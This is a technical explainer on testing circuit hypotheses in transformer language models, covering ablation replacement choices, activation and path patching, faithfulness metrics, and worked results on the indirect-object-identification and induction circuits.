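# Testing circuit hypotheses in neural networks: path patching, causal scrubbing and their use beyond algorithmic tasks

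## Circuits, interventions and the three test tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. A network is a very long series of arithmetic operations whose constants are set by training rather than by a programmer, and researchers try to work back from the arithmetic to a description that a person can follow. Much of their effort goes into finding circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims produce a given behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Proposing a circuit is fairly easy, but testing the proposal requires experiments in which the researcher changes some of the network's internal numbers and records what happens to the output.

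### The transformer as a sum of contributions

Nearly all of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The model then converts the final vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the model assigns a higher probability to that token coming next. A component's activation is the vector it outputs on a given input.

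Circuit work depends on one detail of how the layers connect. A head or an MLP does not overwrite the vector it receives; it adds its own activation to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream, and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer $\ell$ as, in slightly shortened form,

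$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $\text{Attn}_k$ is a sum with one term for each head in layer $k$. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model used very often in this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its final residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding, 144 head activations and 12 MLP activations.

Because a later component's input is a sum, a researcher can split that input by source. Suppose a late component responds to a single direction in the residual stream, and that along this direction the embedding contributes 0.5, head A contributes 2.0 and head B contributes −0.5, for a total of 2.0. If the researcher replaces head A's contribution with the one it makes on a different sentence, say 0.2, and leaves the other two unchanged, the total falls to 0.2. Any change in the component's output is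 then due to the change in head A's contribution.

The split has two limits. First, a step called layer normalisation rescales the vector before each component receives it, by an amount that depends on the whole sum, so the terms are independent only if the scale is held fixed. Barez and colleagues accept this as an approximation. Second, contributions add up on the way into a component, but the component then applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of changing two sources together can be quite different from the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

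Attention heads need a little more detail, since they use their input in three ways. At the position that receives information, a head computes a query, a vector that determines which positions will count as a match. At each position that could supply information, it computes a key, and the dot product of query and key sets how much weight that position gets. It also computes a value at each of those positions, which is the content it passes along in proportion to the weight. In symbols, with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors, the weights are

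$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of where to take information from (queries and keys) is separate from the choice of what to take (values). An earlier component can alter a later head through any of the three, so "head A feeds head B" is an unfinished claim until it specifies which.

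The model is a computational graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the components' contributions to one another. A path is a route along the edges from input to output. A network with two layers has four paths, because the signal can pass through both layers, only the first, only the second, or neither, staying in the residual stream.

### Circuits and circuit hypotheses

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* credits the concept to Chris Olah and colleagues (2020), whose nodes were features, meaning directions in activation space that represent something recognisable. Wang and colleagues use whole attention heads as nodes instead. Both choices are still in use, and a circuit described at one level may not translate neatly into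 the other.

A circuit hypothesis is a precise claim about which components produce a behaviour and, optionally, what each one computes. In a network that checks whether the brackets in a string match, for example, "three heads carry the information that decides the answer" is a claim about location. "One of those heads checks the nesting depth and the other two check the totals" is a claim about computation, and could be false even if the first claim were true. For this reason, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) restrict themselves to location in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, and regard localization as a first step.

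A hypothesis also needs a dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour as a specified set of input-output pairs, because the same part of a network can do different things on different kinds of text. A claim such as "this head copies names" becomes testable once researchers specify which sentences it covers.

### Three tasks

Three tasks recur throughout work on these tests.

**Balanced parentheses.** The model must classify a string of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The correct procedure keeps a running depth, adding one for every "(" and subtracting one for every ")". The string is balanced if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. On "(())" the depth runs 1, 2, 1, 0, so the string is balanced. On "())(" it runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so the string is unbalanced even though it has two of each symbol. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a set of posts from an AI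 safety research group, uses a small transformer that performs this task.

**Induction** is the task of predicting token B after token A when A was followed by B earlier in the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where the tokeniser splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". Given only "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy", but after seeing "Nathan" earlier it becomes much more confident of "athan". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe a mechanism with two heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses that information to find the position after the previous A, and copies the token at that position. They identify induction heads using repeated sequences of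 random tokens, where memorised word pairs don't help.

In **indirect object identification (IOI)**, the model should continue a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generate the prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

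That last figure compares only two names. The average probability of the correct name was 49%, so about half the probability went to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on its own IOI prompts. Stricter scoring is a likely reason for the gap, though the prompts also differ. The paper still uses IOI as its test case, partly because the answer is a single token and partly because there is an existing circuit to compare with.

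The parentheses and induction tasks suit the development of new methods because the correct algorithm is known and the model is small. Knowing the algorithm lets researchers compute every intermediate quantity for every input. For example, they can easily collect pairs of strings that agree on whether the depth ever goes negative but disagree on whether the totals match, and use these pairs to swap activations. A small model has few heads, so researchers can examine each one and run a test thousands of times. Small models can also yield stronger evidence. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large ones.

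An algorithm that solves the task is only a candidate for what the network does. A parenthesis checker could scan from the left or from the right and give identical answers, and a network could get most strings right by a shortcut. IOI adds a further difficulty because GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text and wasn't trained specifically for this task. The simple procedure with names is a guess about how the model works internally until experiments support it.

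### Why looking, or removing one part, is not enough

The easiest evidence to get for a circuit is a plot of attention patterns, the weights that a head gives to each position. Such plots are suggestive, but they leave out the values, so they don't show what the head moved. Nor do they show whether any later component used it. Researchers were already disputing in 2019 whether attention explains a model's output, as Barez and colleagues recount. In IOI, for example, Wang and colleagues found Name Mover Heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit. They also found Negative Name Mover Heads, which attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of whatever they attend to, so attention patterns alone would not distinguish the two groups.

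The next step up is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation so that it no longer carries information about the current input. This is an intervention: the researcher runs the model, overwrites one activation, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares the output with that of the untouched run. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of such a change as

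$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

where $m$ is some measure of the output on input $x$, $z_1$ is the activation's natural value, and $\text{do}(z = z_2)$ means that the researcher forces it to another value. The name for this quantity is the indirect effect, since it captures how much of the input's influence on the output runs through $z$.

Redwood Research describes the usual practice before its own work as "ablate, then measure". Researchers removed a part that was important according to the explanation and checked that performance suffered, or removed a supposedly unimportant part and checked that it did not. Testing parts one at a time can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed IOI well after they ablated any single MLP other than the first, so individual tests would have suggested that the other eleven were unimportant.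 When they ablated all eleven together, the model could no longer do the task.

Ablating a whole group of components can still make them look less important than they are. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or roughly 0.18 on an average of 3.56, because later heads compensated, an effect known as self-repair. The opposite mistake is to infer too much from a large effect. If performance collapses after an ablation, the component mattered in some way, but the collapse is compatible with many explanations of what it was computing.

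A test of a whole explanation has to cover all its parts together. If the hypothesis is that five heads produce the behaviour and the rest are irrelevant, the researcher should replace the activations of all the others in the same run and check whether the behaviour persists. If the hypothesis also specifies what each head computes, then replacing a head's activation with one from another input for which the head should compute the same result should preserve the behaviour. Most methods for running such tests are only a few years old.

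These methods grew out of two lines of work from 2020. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis, an existing statistical framework for studying effects that pass through intermediate variables, to neurons and attention heads. Mueller and colleagues credit them with popularising the approach. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers also used an early form of causal abstraction, which compares a network's internal causes and effects with those of a simpler algorithm, to study how transformers handle negation and word meaning in logical inference. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the theory of causal abstraction in 2021 and 2022, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a generalised version as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The IOI paper and causal scrubbing both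 appeared in late 2022. The IOI paper introduced path patching to trace one head's influence on others, and in April 2023 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to hypotheses with any number of paths. Redwood Research contributed to all three later projects, which partly explains why they share so much vocabulary.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit or explanation reproduces the full model's behaviour when tested by intervention. Completeness is whether the circuit includes every component that matters, which researchers test by damaging the circuit and the full model in the same way and comparing the results. Minimality is whether the circuit needs every component it contains.

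A circuit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, each able to do the task alone. A circuit containing only one of them is faithful, because it performs as well as the full model, but it is incomplete. Ablating that sub-circuit in both leaves the proposed circuit unable to do the task, while the full model can still do it with the other sub-circuit. Including both sub-circuits makes the circuit complete. If it also includes a head that plays no part in the task, it is still faithful and complete but no longer minimal.

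## Choosing what replaces an ablated activation

A tester who ablates a component must choose what replaces its activation. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another input drawn from the dataset. Early projects made different choices. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olsson and colleagues used zeros, Wang and colleagues used means, and Geiger and colleagues prescribed swapping in activations from a second input.

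Zero ablation, resampling and mean ablation test different claims. Suppose a head contributes 4, 5 or 6 along some direction, depending on the input, and a later component works whenever it receives at least 3. Zero ablation tests the claim "this part is unused". It breaks the later component, which relies on the head's steady output, so the claim is false here. Resampling tests the claim "this part carries no relevant information about this input". It inserts a 4, 5 or 6, and the later component still works, so this claim is true. Mean ablation always inserts 5 and gives the same result as resampling here. Both remove whatever varies across the dataset and keep whatever is constant.

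### The objections to zeros and means

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, who developed causal scrubbing, argued in 2022 that researchers should resample a component's activation to show that the component doesn't matter, and raised three objections to the alternatives.

Replacing an activation with zero or its mean takes the model outside its normal range. If a component's activations all lie on a ring, for example, their mean lies in the middle, at a value the component never produces. Training doesn't directly shape how later components respond to such a value. Zeros are slightly easier to defend in a model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, but researchers rarely know how such a model handles the missing activations.

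The second objection is that mean ablation has an unpredictable effect on measured performance. For example, fixing a module's activation at its mean might raise all of a model's estimates by 1, even though the module is irrelevant on the data in question. If the true value is 10 and the original estimate is 12, the error rises from 2 to 3 and the module looks useful. If the original estimate is 8, the error falls from 2 to 1 and the module looks harmful. Replacing the activation with ones from randomly chosen real inputs avoids both mistakes.

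The third is that zeros and means remove variation that later parts of the model may depend on. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that was trained with dropout and has three modules, M1, M2 and M3. It normally uses M1 and M2, but if dropout removes M2, M3 takes over and does almost as well. Some invented numbers show how the two ablations differ. Let the correct answer be $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. M1 outputs $a$, M2 outputs $b$, and the model adds up the outputs of all three modules. M3 outputs $0.9b$ if M2's output is exactly zero, and 0 otherwise.

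- With nothing ablated, the squared error is 0.
- With M2 set to zero, M3 steps in and the model outputs $a + 0.9b$, for a squared error of 0.01. Mean ablation gives the same result, since the mean of $b$ is 0.
- With M2 resampled, its output is still +1 or −1, so M3 stays at 0. Half the time the sign is wrong and the squared error is 4, so the average is 2.

A tester using zero ablation would conclude that M2 does nothing, but one using resampling would find that the model depends on it. Chan and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat unrealistic, though self-repair in GPT-2 small works in a similar way. Nanda warns in *Attribution Patching* that a later head may compensate even when an earlier head is resampled, unless the inserted activation happens to preserve the signal that the earlier head is undamaged.

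Resampling also has a drawback. If the model had lost M2 and had no M3 to replace it, the squared error would have been 1. Resampling doubled that error because it supplied false information, whereas zero ablation supplied none. A fall in performance after resampling therefore reflects both the loss of the right signal and the effect of a wrong one.

Another option, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that least harms the model's performance. Gaussian noising instead adds random noise to the embeddings of key input tokens and leaves the component itself alone. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noising with replacing the tokens by similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" by "The Colosseum". On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak measured importance of the middle MLP layers was two to five times as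 high with noise as with token replacement. On IOI, noise made one early head look harmful, although earlier work had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts this head directly, because the head reads the noisy embeddings, and they recommend token replacement. They call their evidence tentative and don't claim that the results from noise are illusory.

### Where the replacements come from

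With resampling, the tester must also choose the other input, usually called the corrupted prompt. An experiment can only detect components that respond to the difference between the clean prompt and the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations will find components that handle the person, but not those that identify the answer as a country, because they behave the same way on both prompts.

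For the IOI prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", they list several corruptions, each of which traces something different:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What the experiment can locate |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Mary | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | The identity of the indirect object, with its position fixed |
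| John and Mary … Alice | Whatever depends on a name being repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components |

They advise using narrow changes while exploring, because these isolate what each component tracks. They recommend wide changes for confirming a finished hypothesis, because a component that never had to change has not been tested. Mean ablation raises the same issue, since the mean depends on which prompts are averaged.

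### Direction, components and positions

Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts activations from the corrupted prompt, to find which ones the behaviour needs. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts clean activations, to find which ones are enough to restore the behaviour. The two methods can give different results. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A and B both work. Noising A alone breaks the behaviour and so detects A, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A has no effect because B still works, but denoising A is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real transformers contain both arrangements. A head that relies on an earlier head resembles the case where C needs both components, and backup heads resemble the case where either is enough.

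Denoising a single late component can restore the behaviour because its clean activation already reflects what the earlier layers computed. This doesn't show that the earlier layers are irrelevant.

To test a whole circuit, researchers can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the second method leaks more clean information. The restored activations also reach components outside the circuit, so this information can travel along routes that the hypothesis leaves out. Corrupting all the edges outside the circuit blocks those routes.

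Whether a test ablates nodes or edges matters for a similar reason. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. If a hypothesis lists edges but the test ablates nodes, each node in the circuit keeps all its connections, including those that are unimportant under the hypothesis. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task and five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

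Researchers must also choose the token positions at which to ablate. A circuit may include a head only at the second "John", and a strict test would then ablate that head at every other position. A looser test would leave the head intact at every position, so the circuit's score would include any effects the head has at positions outside the hypothesis.

### The output metric

The usual recommendation is to use the logit difference as the metric, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Components add to the residual stream, so their effects on logits are roughly additive too. Probabilities change less evenly. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy misses any change too small to alter the top answer. KL divergence measures the gap between two probability distributions, so it counts any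 departure from the model's output, including changes unrelated to the task.

The logit difference can also be misleading. Suppose it is −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and +3.5 on the clean one. Nanda points out that a patch that wipes out every logit brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50% of performance restored even though the model no longer prefers either answer. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

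Even the order of averaging changes the result. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

### Re-scoring published circuits

In 2024 Miller and colleagues examined how much these choices affect published results. They compared seven earlier projects and found that no two had used the same combination of settings. They then re-scored GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, a four-layer attention-only model's circuit for filling in the next variable name in a Python docstring (the description attached to a function), and Pythia 2.8B's circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

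Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They ablated nodes rather than edges, used means, and distinguished between token positions. Miller and colleagues changed one setting at a time:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. With edges and specific token positions, the combination closest to the stated hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.
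- Resampling gave lower scores than means, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating at every token position lowered the scores.
- Using more prompts to compute the means raised them.
- Averaging percentages prompt by prompt also raised them substantially.

A score above 100% is no better than one equally far below it, because it means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. Edge ablation raised the score in the first result but lowered it for Makou and colleagues, so a tester can't assume that edge ablation is always the harsher test.

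Scores also varied widely around the averages. The circuit did better when the repeated name came first in the sentence. On individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Near-zero logit differences in the full model would produce such outliers, since the score divides by them. The wide middle range is harder to dismiss as an artifact of that division, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

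Results for the other two circuits also depended on the replacement. With edge ablation, the docstring circuit performed significantly better with mean ablation than with resampling. In the sports task, mean-ablating the whole model left about 33% accuracy, which is chance with three sports. Resampling the whole model left 0%, because the replacements came from prompts about an athlete in a different sport and pointed to the wrong answer. The sports circuit itself also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues don't fault its discoverers for this, since they were looking for where the model recalls the fact and never claimed to have the full circuit.

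Miller and colleagues base their main argument on a model whose algorithm they knew exactly. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, and one of its example models outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in this model carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit, whereas resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the truth while testing search methods based on resampling, and none of the three methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the truth instead, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

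They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". They recommend zeros if a researcher wants the IOI circuit to include whatever decides that the next word should be a name, and mean activations if the question is which name the model picks once that is settled. Chan and colleagues disagree, because they consider zeros a flawed way to test irrelevance. The two positions are partly compatible, since a tester can want to remove constant information and still worry that zeros push the model out of its normal range. Three circuits and a toy model can't establish how large the shifts usually are, but the Tracr case is enough to show that two different circuits can both be correct for the same prompts if the ablations differ.

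### Practice since 2024

Later benchmarks have dealt with the problem mostly by fixing the choices. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, cite Miller and colleagues for the point that the corrupted input largely defines the task. They therefore pair every prompt with fixed alternatives, and they evaluate all circuits by resampling from these. They use the logit difference $m$ and define faithfulness as

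$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. The last term matters. If the full model's difference is 3.5 and the circuit's is 2.8, the circuit scores 80% when the fully ablated model is at 0, but 90% when it is at −3.5. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopted the benchmark's metrics for a public competition.

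Fixing the ablation choices makes methods comparable, but it does not make any one ablation correct. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one search method scored 0.03 on the benchmark's distance measure, where 0 is perfect, when it replaced activations with resampled values, and 0.29 when it replaced them with means. Mueller and colleagues expected such a gap, partly because the evaluation also used resampling.

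Practice outside the benchmark still varies. OpenAI uses mean ablation in its work on models with sparse weights. Some papers now repeat their tests with another replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros, which it calls arbitrary, and re-runs its main experiments with means. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which searches for backup heads in the IOI task, tried four replacements. Its ranking of heads scored between 0.941 and 0.974 out of 1, while the ranking from ablating heads one at a time scored between 0.603 (with zeros) and 0.753 (with means). Other circuits are far less stable. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluates circuits by resampling, and when it switched to means, docstring circuits in two models scored 0.00, though a third still scored 0.92.

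For another person to reproduce a score, a test report has to state:

- the model, the prompts and the number of prompts;
- the replacement value, the dataset it came from and that dataset's size, and for resampling, how the inputs were paired and whether one input supplied all the replacements;
- which prompt the model ran on, and whether the test changed the circuit or everything outside it;
- whether it changed nodes, edges or whole paths, and at which token positions;
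- the metric, the baseline, the order of averaging and the spread across prompts.

The test of the IOI circuit runs GPT-2 small on clean prompts from 15 templates. It replaces each attention head's activation with its mean at every token position where the circuit doesn't include that head. The means are separate for each position and come from about seven prompts per template, each with three different names. The ablated model's average logit difference is 87% of the full model's.

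## Testing where a behaviour is located with path patching

The test of the IOI circuit ablates nodes, so it changes everything that a head sends to later components. Many circuit hypotheses are narrower, such as that a head matters only because of what it sends to one later head. Path patching tests these hypotheses by replacing only what one component sends to another along chosen paths.

### Direct and indirect effects

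The idea comes from statistics. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies, which can themselves cause thrombosis. Comparing women who take the pill with women who don't gives the total effect, in which the two influences partly cancel.

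The same split appears in a three-step network where A = x, B = 2A + 1 and the output is A + B. The clean input is 5 and the other input is 1.

| What takes its value from input 1 | A as the output receives it | B | Output | Fall from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| A, everywhere | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A, only as sent to the output | 1 | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| A, only as sent to B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

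A's total effect of 12 is the sum of a direct effect of 4 and an indirect effect of 8 through B.

Replacing A as a whole node gives the total of 12 but doesn't show how it splits between the direct route and the route through B. Replacing B as a whole node gives 8, so a tester might subtract that from 12 and attribute the remaining 4 to the direct route. The subtraction works only because the network is so small that B has no input besides A and no third component could have carried the 4. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, by contrast, reads a sum of contributions from the embedding, 132 heads and 11 MLPs.

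Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that whole-component patching can't distinguish. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's output as input and boosts or partly cancels A's signal. Patching either component changes the output in both arrangements, but patching just the direct link from A to the output changes it only in the second.

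*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses "total effect" for the result of replacing a whole node, while *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses "indirect effect" for the same experiment. "Indirect effect" makes sense if effects are measured from the model's input, as in the formula from Mueller and colleagues, because any effect that passes through a component is then indirect. In the table above, effects are measured from the component itself.

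The effects of 4 and 8 adding up to the total effect also depends on the network being linear, as Pearl shows. Suppose the output is A × B instead. The clean input gives 55 and the other input gives 3, so the total effect is 52. Replacing only the direct link gives 1 × 11 = 11, a fall of 44. Replacing only the link to B gives 5 × 3 = 15, a fall of 40. The two falls add up to 84, which is more than the total effect.

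The parts do add up if the tester replaces one link and then the other in the same run, measuring each fall from where the last one ended. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) gives the rule for any set of paths. But the size of each fall depends on the order. Starting with the direct link gives falls of 44 and 8, whereas starting with the link to B gives 40 and 12.

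Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the surplus of 32 an interaction effect and prove that it vanishes when the output responds linearly to the changes. Noising includes the interaction and denoising leaves it out, so B's effect is 40 by noising and 8 by denoising. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI by each method. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names dropped to 0.15. The effect measured for a path in a real model therefore isn't a fixed share of a total.

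### From a set of paths to a score

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned path patching into a test of a complete hypothesis. The researcher writes the model as a graph, lists the paths from input to output that matter for the behaviour, and treats all others as unimportant. The researcher also chooses a dataset of input pairs and a measure of how far apart two outputs are. The graph can be as detailed as the hypothesis requires, with layers split into heads or the input split into tokens.

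The next step is to treeify the model, which means rewriting it so that every path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path. Treeification gives each appearance its own label:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

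With the same value in all four places, the treeified model gives exactly the original output. Suppose the hypothesis is that both layers matter but the second doesn't use the first layer's output. The only unimportant path then runs through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, so the tester changes only $x_3$. Swapping a whole node can't isolate this path, because replacing the output of $f_0$ would also change the copy that goes straight to the end, and replacing the output of $f_1$ would also change what it computes from $x_2$.

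The tester then feeds the clean input $x_r$ to every path in the hypothesis and the other input $x_c$ to all the rest. With $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ for the result, the average unexplained effect is

$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen measure of difference and the average runs over the input pairs. If the hypothesis is right, this is close to zero. For scale, the average total effect is the difference that results from changing the input on every path:

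$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\right]$$

The proportion explained is $1 - \text{AUE}/\text{ATE}$, as a percentage.

In the linear toy network, the treeified form is $x_0 + (2x_1 + 1)$. To test the hypothesis that only the path through B matters, the tester changes $x_0$ to 1 and leaves $x_1$ at 5. The output is 12, the unexplained effect is 4, and the proportion explained is 1 − 4/12, or 67%. For the hypothesis that only the direct path matters, the output is 8 and the proportion explained is 33%. The proportion can fall below 0% when changing some of the paths affects the output more than changing all of them.

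The total effect can also be so large that a poor hypothesis scores well. Suppose $\delta$ is the absolute difference in loss, and a confident model has a loss of 0.1 on clean inputs and 10.1 when every path gets the wrong input. A hypothesis that brings the loss to 1.1 scores 90%, although this is eleven times the clean loss.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give all the unimportant paths the same $x_c$ for several reasons. If three components compute the same function and a later one averages them, a shared input produces an average that the network could really have produced, whereas three different inputs may produce one that matches no single input. Sharing also lets the researcher discard two paths that cancel each other, as when a layer erases part of what the residual stream carries. Each of these paths would look important if it were changed separately. Discarding them makes the result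 depend on their continuing to cancel, which is one reason the claim covers only the dataset used. Sharing is also faster, because software can compute a term such as $f_0(x_c)$ once and reuse it.

### Measuring one link at a time

Wang and colleagues used path patching for a narrower purpose in the IOI paper, where they measured how much one sender affects one receiver or group of receivers. The sender is an attention head. The receiver is the query, key or value input of later heads, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. Their procedure takes four runs:

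1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save those too.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted activation, while holding every other head at its clean activation. Record what the receiver gets.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time with the recorded value inserted at the receiver. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

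Holding the other heads fixed in run 3 blocks the routes that pass through them. In the toy network, holding B at 11 while A changes to 1 gives an output of 12, just as replacing the direct link did. MLPs are still recomputed in run 3, so a "direct" route can pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. When they patched the path from each head to the logits, the logit difference dropped sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), which they named Name Movers. Next they looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries and found four S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8, which turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name. Four earlier heads affect the values of the S-Inhibition Heads. Two of these attend from the second appearance of the repeated name to the first, and the other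 two are induction heads. They then searched for heads that affect the induction heads' keys and found 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the previous token.

This narrower sense is still common. Barez and colleagues define path patching as replacing what passes along a single edge. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses the technique to find four groups of heads one after another, and *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to pairs of heads from a set already judged important.

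A large drop shows that an edge matters, but only a test of the full set of paths can show that the edges found so far are enough to produce the behaviour. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) note in *IPE* that changing one edge affects every path that uses it. To isolate one complete path, they calculate how the first component's message changes, pass only that change to the next component, and repeat this until they reach the logits. The number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the model, so nobody can check them all.

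### Induction heads in a two-layer model

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction on a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. They used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as the one that copies information about each token to the next position, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads. They ran the model on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out web texts and measured the absolute change in the loss on each actual next token. Replacing the input to all paths through the two induction heads with another random text changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. They scored this change as 0%, so a hypothesis's score measures how much of these two heads' effect it explains.

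In the simplest account, each input of an induction head has one source. The query comes directly from the current token, the value directly from the token to be copied, and the key through head 0.0. The initial hypotheses kept only these paths. The next version added paths through the other first-layer heads, because several of them attend partly to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the token there. For the key, it also removed all tokens earlier than the one immediately before the token to be copied.

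| Part of the hypothesis under test | Initial paths | Revised paths |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | about 53% | 55.8% |
| All three at once | 28.2% | 48.6% |

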